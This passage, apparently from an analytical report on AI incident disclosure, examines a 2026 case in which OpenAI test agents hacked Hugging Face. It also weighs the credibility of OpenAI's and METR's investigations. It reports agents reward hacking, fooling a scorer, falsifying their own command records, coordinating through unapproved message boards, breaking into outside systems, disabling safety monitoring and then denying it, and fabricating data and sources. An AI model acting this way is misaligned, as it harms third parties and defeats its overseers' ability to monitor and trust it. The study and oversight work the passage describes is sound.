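| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes a shared software service, and responders find that someone has gained administrator-level control of it. |
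| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and rebuild the message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unidentified AI agent has attacked it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its data. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. |
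| 21 July | OpenAI publicly takes responsibility. |

OpenAI therefore had three warnings before the attack. After the second, its staff knew about both the message board and the test the agents were taking. OpenAI said the leaders who handled the July crash did not know the board existed or why it mattered.

The company shut down the research model, paused some training of newer models, and delayed the release of its next model, Astra. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their own models had also hacked real systems during tests.

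### What OpenAI admitted

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It wrote in the post that the incident "should never have occurred", and traced the agents' behaviour to four problems.

The first was reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing it properly. The second was persistence. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to go beyond what they were allowed to do. Agents had also learned to communicate through unapproved channels, and they adopted goals from one another with little suspicion. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted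 "GO" on the board.

OpenAI also acknowledged that its training had probably made things worse. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing and the more serious forms of unauthorised communication both became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model.

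OpenAI already had software that checks a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working, for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI calculated that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This admission is damaging, but it also supports the comforting conclusion that the company had the right tool and failed to use it. OpenAI had refined its monitoring with hindsight, so it was partly testing the software on a problem whose answer it already knew. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff who received one on 27 June let the test continue.

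One of OpenAI's promised remedies does address that decision. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. It also promised stricter isolation for its tests, and clearer rules on who must respond to an incident and who can stop a run. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It plans to reward agents during training for stopping safely when a task is impossible. Some changes were in place by August, while others, such as a tool for halting tests across the company, were still in development. For oversight, OpenAI pointed to an internal group of safety leaders and a committee of its foundation's board.

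This was a serious confession, judged by how much an admission hurts the company. OpenAI told state investigators and potential litigants that its training had rewarded break-ins, that its monitors were not running and that its staff had seen the warning signs. But some of this was already public. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that people familiar with the investigation told Reuters a month before this confession that OpenAI had missed the days-long attack.

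OpenAI said that the security company CrowdStrike had validated its key findings, but readers relied on OpenAI's account of what CrowdStrike had confirmed. OpenAI had retained CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers, an arrangement that can let a company claim legal privilege over the work.

### Criticism of its facts

Few critics disputed OpenAI's chronology. Hugging Face had its own logs and had published its own account on 29 July, so OpenAI could not easily have described the break-in differently. Hugging Face, as the injured party, held some of the evidence, unlike the patients in a hospital scandal or the woman whom the Cruise car dragged.

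The clearest disagreement was about why the agents attacked. In the technical report, OpenAI said they were looking for solutions to the test. METR and Redwood Research told Fortune that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The difference matters because an agent that hides its cheating is more worrying than one that only cheats. But in its own blog post, OpenAI mostly agreed with the outsiders. It said that most agents already had the right answer and kept attacking Hugging Face because they expected the scorer to reject it. They were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had found the answer.

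A weaker part of the technical report is its description of the incident as an "outlier scenario" that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The attack was unusual in scale, but the behaviour behind it was less unusual, according to OpenAI's own evidence about training. The cases that came out in September and October made the description harder to defend.

OpenAI had also updated its account several times in July and August. In one update, it said that Astra was not involved, according to Dubach's blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which defends dated corrections as better than silent ones. The August report then said that a model from the same family as Astra had gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Both statements can be true, since this was a different model and its actions played no part in the attack on Hugging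 Face. But the second statement would probably have surprised a reader of the first.

### Criticism of its frankness

Most complaints were about what OpenAI had left out. Forlini noted that the technical report omitted the instructions researchers had given the agents, and that it contained no code, though Hugging Face's shorter report did. Without the instructions, outsiders cannot judge how far OpenAI's wording encouraged the agents to succeed by any means.

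The AI safety blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered the report corporate and unreflective. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that it quoted almost no reasoning from either the models or OpenAI's employees. The complaint about the models applies only to the technical report, because the accompanying blog post quotes the agents at length, including some embarrassing passages.

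OpenAI did not explain why the team that saw the message board in May failed to raise the alarm, or why staff let the test continue in June. It said it was still reviewing how it had handled the early signs. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some of those signs "could have triggered an earlier response", but it expressed more regret in the blog post, writing that they "should have".

A month later, journalists supplied some of what was missing. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. OpenAI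 told the newspaper that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems. In November, Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traced staff concerns about security to before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022.

The technical report does not mention the emails. OpenAI had said that it was focusing on technical lessons, which is legitimate for an engineering document. But the company therefore admitted a gap in its monitoring without telling readers that employees had warned its executives about monitoring. The omission spared its managers, though it does not prove that OpenAI intended to spare them. Its engineers may have written the report without knowing about the emails, which would be a reason to have somebody else investigate the executives.

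### Regular disclosure

On 17 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, its term for cases where an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", and it released six cases at once. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the six as varying in severity but less serious than the Hugging Face attack.

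In the first, a version of Astra in training left notes telling itself not to be subservient to people. OpenAI counted 27 instances. GPT-5.6 Sol had also written notes during training, advising its future self to hide mistakes from the person overseeing it. Another model could not find earnings figures for a California county, even after using exposed login details without permission, so it made the figures up. One invented a web page to cite as the source for an answer it had worked out itself. In the last two cases, agents again communicated in ways nobody had authorised, once through a message board like the one in July and once by uploading files to public websites.

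No outsider had forced OpenAI to disclose these cases, and some were embarrassing. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which incidents to publish. The company noted that the industry had no common standard and said it wanted to develop one with other developers and regulators.

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The long delay may have been due to a backlog. But because of it, people learned about most of the failures after OpenAI had announced its reforms, when the company could present the failures as part of an older problem.

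On 20 October, OpenAI described two more recent cases. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

That is probably the most candid statement in the series. A company that mainly wanted to reassure people would have offered a cause and a fix, as OpenAI did in August. The two cases also cast doubt on the August remedies, several of which work only if agents don't tamper with monitoring.

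### What others revealed

OpenAI adopted its framework after outsiders exposed an incident it had kept quiet. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers had reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

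Reuters reported that the agents were OpenAI's and had used the wiki to cheat on tests, among other things, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard*. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework within weeks. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents.

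The wiki was obscure and the agents did little obvious harm there, so OpenAI may have thought the episode too minor to announce. But the agents were using an outside website as a message board, the same behaviour that had led to the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone judging whether that attack was an outlier would have wanted to know about the wiki episode.

The breach of an Australian government system is harder to excuse. In June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If OpenAI knew about the breach long before it told the government, the delay was a serious failure of candour. If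 it found out only shortly before, it had gone months without noticing that its agent had entered a health system, which would also be a serious failure, though not one of candour.

A company also needs to tell the victim of a breach directly, whether or not it publishes a report. A government whose system has been breached needs the details immediately so that it can check what the intruder saw and fix the vulnerability.

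### Whether the self-criticism earned trust

Commentators generally believed OpenAI's admissions, but many did not trust the company more for making them. In *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, an article for the technology site Engadget, Washenko (2026) welcomed the August report's transparency but added that "real trust in its people would be better". In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, written after the story about the employees' emails, Marcus (2026) called for OpenAI's management to be replaced. Marcus is a longstanding critic of the company, so his reaction is weak evidence of how anyone else's view changed.

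OpenAI received more credit for a disclosure it made before the public knew of its role in the attack. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model built for long tasks had misbehaved during limited internal use, in ways OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI had paused access to the model while it built new safeguards. Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI had "done a good thing" by pausing and by describing the problem in detail, although he thought the problem was fundamental. OpenAI published the report on 20 July, the day its investigators connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack, though the timing may have been a coincidence.

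These views come from people who write about technology for a living and who had often formed an opinion of OpenAI long before. Surveys give a better idea of what the wider public thought, but they cover AI companies in general. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59 per cent of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. That was more than a year before the Hugging Face incident, so it shows only that OpenAI was addressing a sceptical audience. Even polls taken before and after the August report would be hard to interpret, because the news about the German wiki broke nine days after the report.

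In the absence of better evidence, the imaginary reader from the earlier calculations can show how admissions and omissions might balance. Suppose, as before, that a damaging admission raises the probability she gives to the company being candid from 50 to 95 per cent. She then learns that outsiders have exposed an incident the company did not disclose. If that is five times as likely to happen to a self-serving company as to a candid one, her estimate falls to 80 per cent. A second such discovery lowers it to 44 per cent, below the 50 per cent she started with.

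She should count the discoveries separately only if they are independent. But the example shows why a company can publish an unusually frank report and still lose trust within weeks.

Counting every omission equally would be unfair. OpenAI published far more about its agents than the law seems to have required, and a company that disclosed nothing would have given outsiders fewer leads. Readers have good reason to believe its admissions, which have mostly held up, but less reason to assume that its list of incidents or its account of its executives' decisions is complete.

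The UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests AI models, faced a similar problem when it published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own cybersecurity testing. Its reputation depends on testing dangerous models safely, so it had a stake in how the report described its mistake, though perhaps a smaller one than a company with products to sell and shareholders to reassure. It also chose what to say about that mistake, much like a health department investigating itself, but with no judge involved.

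## Outside investigators admitted by the company

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI and a group of three outsiders published separate accounts of the Hugging Face attack. Two of the outsiders, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they are. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, joined as a METR contractor and was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how people can keep control of models they don't trust. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents had attacked mainly to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer, and that some had falsified records of their own actions.

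Most commentators seem to have believed the investigators. Several also complained that the investigation was not independent, because OpenAI had invited the investigators and set their terms.

### The dates and the questions

After OpenAI took responsibility for the attack in July, METR urged companies to let independent researchers investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the companies' own work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On 29 July OpenAI agreed terms with the investigators, who arrived that evening for what they expected to be a two-day visit. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* described OpenAI's decision to let them in as voluntary. OpenAI could therefore decide whether to start the investigation and who would carry it out.

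OpenAI also set the dates that the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and between 13 and 19 July the agents gained full administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers. The investigators could not pursue either episode. Almost all of their data came from 7 July onwards, so they could say little even about the first 11 days of the permitted period.

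The agreement listed seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such incidents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour.

The investigators concluded that the test had encouraged cheating. Its creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, which gave an agent assigned one of them a strong reason to look for ways to cheat. However, the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training, so they could not say how far the training was also to blame. OpenAI discussed its training in its own report and was fairly critical of itself,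 but no outsider had checked whether it was critical enough.

Several other questions were out of scope, including whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how badly the agents had compromised OpenAI's security, and whether its safeguards had worked. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's own inquiry or its promised remedies either. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and it was not their job to confirm it. Because the two reports came out together, readers could easily have assumed that the outsiders were vouching for the company's account.

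### The evidence

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts, which record everything an agent did and the reasoning it wrote along the way. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in. Such a search will probably find the agents that attacked but miss many that only exchanged messages.

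Wijk and colleagues raised questions about the data in a first private report to OpenAI and complained in a second that the data were incomplete. OpenAI invited them back after each report, for visits on 5–6 August and 15–16 August. For the last visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

They then checked how complete this larger collection was by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this sample, they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that the transcripts recorded slightly over 90 per cent of the activity itself.

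This was a good check, because a company that had held back awkward transcripts would have struggled to pass it. But the check depended on OpenAI supplying a complete copy of the board. The investigators had worked directly with only 1.2 million of about 20 million entries, the ones in the agents' usual message format. They went through the rest with an OpenAI researcher and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication. OpenAI also assured them that it had not redacted the transcripts, and they saw no sign that it had.

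The agents were another source of doubt about the evidence. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had at some point appeared to run one command while really running another. The investigators found small, obvious experiments but could not rule out subtler ones. The examiner these agents meant to fool was a piece of software, but few other investigators have to consider whether the subject of their inquiry has rewritten the records to deceive an examiner at all.

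The investigators also could not use the research model that had run nearly all the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. That was a sensible precaution, but it left the investigators, who could describe the agents' actions, with little means of testing what caused them. Nobody could give the model easier tasks or different instructions and see whether it still misbehaved.

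Three people had six days to review more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They could not read everything, so they gave much of the work to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had run the rest of the agents. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which they could only spot-check. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript work, half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

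Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The investigators worried that its summaries might make the agents look more innocent, or cleverer and better coordinated, than they were. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra said the team did not believe Sol had deceived them, but had no way to confirm this.

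A model from another developer would have been less likely to share Sol's sympathies, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its confidential records. The investigators could have avoided that by running a freely downloadable model on OpenAI's own machines, although setting one up would have used some of their six days. More time would have helped most, because they thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors.

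### Payment and redaction

METR does not accept payment from companies for independent assessments, and it took none from OpenAI. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, which the investigators valued at about $400,000. In *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported their warning that depending on AI could weaken the investigation. The free use did not enrich anyone, so it was more like access to an archive than a fee. But it gave OpenAI some control over how much evidence the investigators could review, because they had to ask the company to raise Sol's usual rate limits when these proved too low.

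OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove anything else that was not already public. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI let them publish 30. They paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the research model.

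The investigators stated at the top of the published report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which described a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had included a similar statement. Such a statement means readers do not have to take the company's word for whether a redaction matters. WilmerHale's lawyers gave no such assurance about the six paragraphs that OpenAI published on Altman's dismissal.

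However, the assurance covers only the conclusions the investigators reached. The redacted context about the research model's training may have had little bearing on their seven questions, but it could have been essential to finding out where the behaviour came from, which they were not allowed to ask.

Readers can see most redactions, but they cannot see what the investigators changed after OpenAI commented on their draft. Wijk and colleagues disclosed that they made corrections in response and also edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

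### The fifth footnote

In their fifth footnote, they wrote that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies and that it does not want to discourage companies from sharing information about incidents. They said their concern that the report might make developers less willing to invite outsiders next time had influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They added that they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

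An investigator who takes no money from a company can still want the company to invite them back. British judges who lead inquiries usually face less of this pressure, because their careers do not depend on the next minister choosing them. METR, by contrast, would struggle to do much of its work if AI companies stopped admitting it.

The investigators also had an unselfish reason to worry. If a harsh report persuaded every AI company to keep outsiders away, the public would know less about the next incident. Someone who cared only about public safety might therefore soften a sentence to preserve access. But readers cannot tell which sentences the investigators softened, or for which reason. Readers could have judged for themselves if the investigators had published a list of the changes they made after OpenAI's comments.

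The investigators deserve credit for admitting all this. They had no obvious reason to tell readers that a wish for future access had affected their drafting, unless it was true and they thought readers should know. The footnote also shows that any bias probably favors the company, since investigators who are afraid of deterring companies will tend to be too kind to them. Readers can therefore have more confidence in the damning findings, and have reason to be more careful with compliments such as the one in the same footnote, where the investigators thank OpenAI for being "very forthcoming".

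### Belief and doubt

The findings changed some people's minds. Platformer's columnist had believed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test, and corrected the mistake using the outside report. After reading both reports, Axios ranked the episode among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Mowshowitz had been disappointed by OpenAI's account, but was astonished by the outside report in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026).

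Mowshowitz's two reactions are worth comparing because both reports were critical of OpenAI and appeared on the same day. But his reactions do not show that readers trust outsiders more. He may have found the outside report more informative, since it contained more new material and quoted the agents at greater length.

Others were troubled by how little OpenAI had let the investigators do. Jackson and Ford called the new details "scary" and the limits of the investigation "terrifying". In *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) asked why the investigators had only six days on site, could look only at the attack on Hugging Face, and had no access to the main model. He quoted Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation this way.

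Kahn also asked why OpenAI had not preserved about 10 per cent of the agents' logs. That question is a little unfair, because the investigators attributed the gaps partly to the agents' virtual computers resetting themselves and did not suggest that OpenAI had thrown anything away.

The complaint about scope is stronger. Lovely (2026) objected in *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control* that OpenAI had not explained what it meant for its agents to take over a group of its own research computers. OpenAI disclosed that episode itself but said very little about it, and the investigators could not fill the gap. For anyone worried about losing control of AI, the days after 13 July may matter more than the attack on Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena, in *OpenAI models went rogue. We urgently need a better ‘hugging face’ investigation*, drew on the report's findings and called for an agency that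 could investigate such incidents fully.

Some people who discussed the report online went further, arguing that nobody should call it independent when OpenAI could edit it. Others thought it was far better than having only the company's account. Part of this disagreement is about whether "independent" describes the organisation or the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) correctly called METR and Redwood "independent research firms", since OpenAI does not own or employ them. But an independent organisation can still carry out an investigation whose terms someone else has set.

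The investigators anticipated some of this criticism. They argued that companies should bring in outsiders early, and that OpenAI had set an "excellent precedent" by doing so during its own inquiry. They also stressed that OpenAI had twice given them more time and data when they pointed out problems. The extra visits mattered because the team did not discover until its second-to-last day that agents had tampered with their transcripts. A report based on the original two-day visit would have missed this finding, which was one of the most alarming.

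That is a good defence of how OpenAI behaved once the investigators arrived. It does not answer the complaint about who was in charge, because no independent body commissioned the investigation and OpenAI could have refused any request.

### Why people believed it anyway

The commentators' reaction was not quite conditional credibility, because they trusted a critical report and still thought the arrangements behind it were unsatisfactory.

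This is consistent if influence over scope works differently from influence over a verdict. A damning finding suggests that the investigators are free, but a company that controls the scope does not need to corrupt them. It can let honest people answer some questions truthfully and prevent them from asking others. Their honesty is then a reason to believe their answers, but almost no evidence about the questions they could not ask.

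The imaginary reader from the earlier calculations can show how this works. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that something worse than the published findings happened outside the permitted dates. She also thinks that a company with something worse to hide would exclude those dates 80 per cent of the time. A company with nothing to hide would exclude them 40 per cent of the time, because it wanted a quick report. Learning that OpenAI excluded them raises her estimate from 50 to 67 per cent:

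P(worse | excluded) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

She could believe everything in the report about the permitted dates and still have that suspicion. If the investigators had chosen the same dates for their own reasons, she would have learned nothing from the choice about what OpenAI wanted to hide, and her estimate would have stayed at 50 per cent. An independent person who sets the scope can therefore make a report more reassuring even without finding anything new.

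Some commentators may also have believed the findings because the findings matched their existing views. Mowshowitz wrote that the findings were even more "exactly what has been predicted" than he had expected. Someone who has warned for years that AI agents might deceive people and work together against instructions needs little persuading that some have done so.

The investigators had been worried about these risks too. According to Platformer, Cotra wrote afterwards that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. A sceptic could suspect them of the same knowledge bias as the environmentalist in the 1978 experiment, because their findings went against the interests of the company that had let them in but not against their own earlier opinions. However, they published many of the agents' own words, and OpenAI, which had good reason to prefer a milder story, agreed with their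 main finding about the agents' motives.

A favourable report on the same terms would have been a more revealing test. Suppose the same three people had concluded, after six days and with a company-approved list of questions, that the agents had done nothing very alarming. The critics who accepted the real findings would probably have cited the dates, the redactions and the missing model as reasons to dismiss this report. They might well have been right, because limits on an investigation are more likely to hide real problems than to produce false ones, and so weaken a reassuring conclusion much more than an alarming one.

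### Evaluators who stay

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to wait for an invitation, which came after OpenAI had taken responsibility. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to give outsiders continuing access. Outside evaluators who work inside a company under such an agreement are called embedded assessors.

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests models for deception, Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave, and Goodfire studies what happens inside them.

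| Arrangement | Access | What the company can do to a report |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, July–August 2026 | Three investigators, six days on site, data on request | Redact any non-public information other than the general terms |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Six people with employee-like access | Require narrow redactions, but not veto the report |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, November 2026 | Continuing access within a scope agreed with each | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

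An outside assessor with continuing access might notice an incident before the company discloses it, or one that the company would never have disclosed, such as OpenAI's agents posting on the German wiki. Assessors who know the company's systems also need less time to work out what the data means, which should make readers more confident in their competence.

OpenAI has already let outsiders examine one of the subjects it excluded in August. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI had made better monitoring one of its main promises after the Hugging Face attack, so these findings are some outside evidence about whether it will work, and they are somewhat worrying.

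Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their day-to-day access, but bank examiners work for the government and the bank cannot remove them, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company wants them there. The concern that METR's investigators described in their fifth footnote is likely to grow as the access becomes more valuable, because METR will have more to lose. METR now has people inside two of the leading developers, which lets it compare them, but it would suffer badly if either company ended the arrangement.

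Assessors who work alongside a company's staff for months may also come to like them or share their assumptions, and neither the assessors nor their readers would easily notice.

Having four organisations at OpenAI gives some protection against both problems. One of them can contradict another, and if OpenAI dropped one after a harsh report, people would probably notice. The protection is weaker if each has a separate scope, because no two of them might then examine the same question.

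Of the powers a company can keep over publication, a veto would be the most dangerous, because readers might never learn that a report existed. Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's reports, but its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but the company can ask them to wait, and an assessor who hopes to stay may find it difficult to refuse. A delay can do harm if the company releases a model in the meantime.

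### A partly favourable verdict

METR's reviews of Anthropic are closer to a test of conditional credibility than the Hugging Face report was, because METR partly agreed with the company. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report claiming that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims nobody intended. On 20 October METR published its review of the section containing that claim.

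METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or how it had trained the models. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

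This verdict is much less comforting than "low risk" sounds. If the models were safe mainly because they were limited, the next, more capable model might not be safe. A captured reviewer would probably have praised the safeguards instead, since Anthropic could take credit for them and they might still work next year.

In the earlier capture example, free investigators wrote 18 of the 58 exonerating reports, or 31 per cent. Suppose that 80 per cent of the free investigators who clear a company also criticise its case as severely as METR did, while only 20 per cent of captured ones do. About 14 of the reports that both clear and criticise the company would then come from free investigators and 8 from captured ones. A reader of such a report would put the chance that its author is free at 64 per cent, slightly above the 60 per cent she started with.

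Severe criticism can therefore repair most of the damage that a favourable conclusion does to an honest reviewer's credibility. It would repair less if captured reviewers also criticised in order to seem independent. If they did so half the time, a reader would put the chance that the reviewer is honest at only 42 per cent. METR's criticism was probably not tactical, because a company that only wanted the review to look balanced would be unlikely to choose the criticism that it might not notice a growing danger.

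Nobody seems to have polled readers about the review, so it is unknown whether they reason this way. Anthropic's supporters and critics can each quote METR accurately, the first on its agreement that the risk was low and the second on its finding that Anthropic's case was inadequate. Journalists likewise emphasised different halves of the WilmerHale and Quinn Emanuel findings. A survey could give some people only METR's agreement, others only its criticism and others both, then ask each group how biased METR seemed. That would show more directly than any of these cases whether criticism makes a favourable verdict easier to believe.

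METR's next findings were less favourable, but harder for outsiders to check. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The same day, METR published a review of what Anthropic's August risk report had said about the acceleration, and concluded that the company had understated it.

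Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. This is a respectable reason, because anyone who thinks AI is already developing too quickly should not want Anthropic to publish such evidence. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

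In the Hugging Face report, the investigators could assure readers that OpenAI had removed little that mattered to their conclusions. Here readers knew that the best evidence was missing, and had to rely on METR's honesty and judgement. They had some reason to trust METR, since it had contradicted the company that gave it access. But readers who thought METR tended to overestimate the pace of AI progress could not examine the evidence themselves, and neither could other research groups that wanted to check the estimate.

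The missing evidence soon became relevant to what Anthropic told investors. The company's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR had just published an estimate of a speed-up it believed was already happening. Investors who wanted to know whether current models alone should have triggered the threshold could not examine most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

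## Public investigators of accidents and intrusions

METR can examine an AI company's systems only as long as the company agrees. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, does not need a company's permission. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a public body with far weaker powers than the NTSB, investigated computer intrusions until January 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed all its members.

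### How the NTSB investigates

Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 and passed a law in 1974 that cut its remaining ties to the Department of Transportation. That department's agencies regulate aircraft and cars, and a regulator's mistakes may contribute to an accident. The president nominates the NTSB's five board members, the Senate confirms them, and a permanent staff investigates the accidents.

The NTSB must investigate civil aircraft accidents in the United States, but it can choose which road crashes to examine. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the director of the NTSB's highway safety office can order an investigation, so neither the manufacturer nor the transport department decides whether one happens. Investigators can enter the site, take away wreckage, copy records and question anyone with relevant knowledge. They can also issue subpoenas (legal orders to testify or produce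 evidence) and ask a federal court to enforce them.

Even with these powers, the NTSB relies on the companies it investigates. It has only about 400 employees, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*, so it invites organisations with the right expertise to join an investigation as "parties". A party's staff or products must have been involved in the accident, and it must be able to supply technical specialists to help establish the facts. Parties may not send lawyers or anyone who represents claimants or insurers. They can propose findings and a probable cause in writing, but the NTSB writes the analysis and decides the cause itself.

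A company that becomes a party to an NTSB investigation gives up some control over information. OpenAI and Cruise could both hear their lawyers' findings before deciding what to publish. If a party to an NTSB investigation reviews its own conduct, it must give the NTSB the findings and identify any parts it considers legally privileged. The NTSB then decides whether the investigation requires it to make them public. It can also publish a company's confidential business information to support an important finding, after giving the company at least ten days' notice and a chance to comment. The NTSB therefore has the final say on redactions, which OpenAI had in the Hugging Face investigation.

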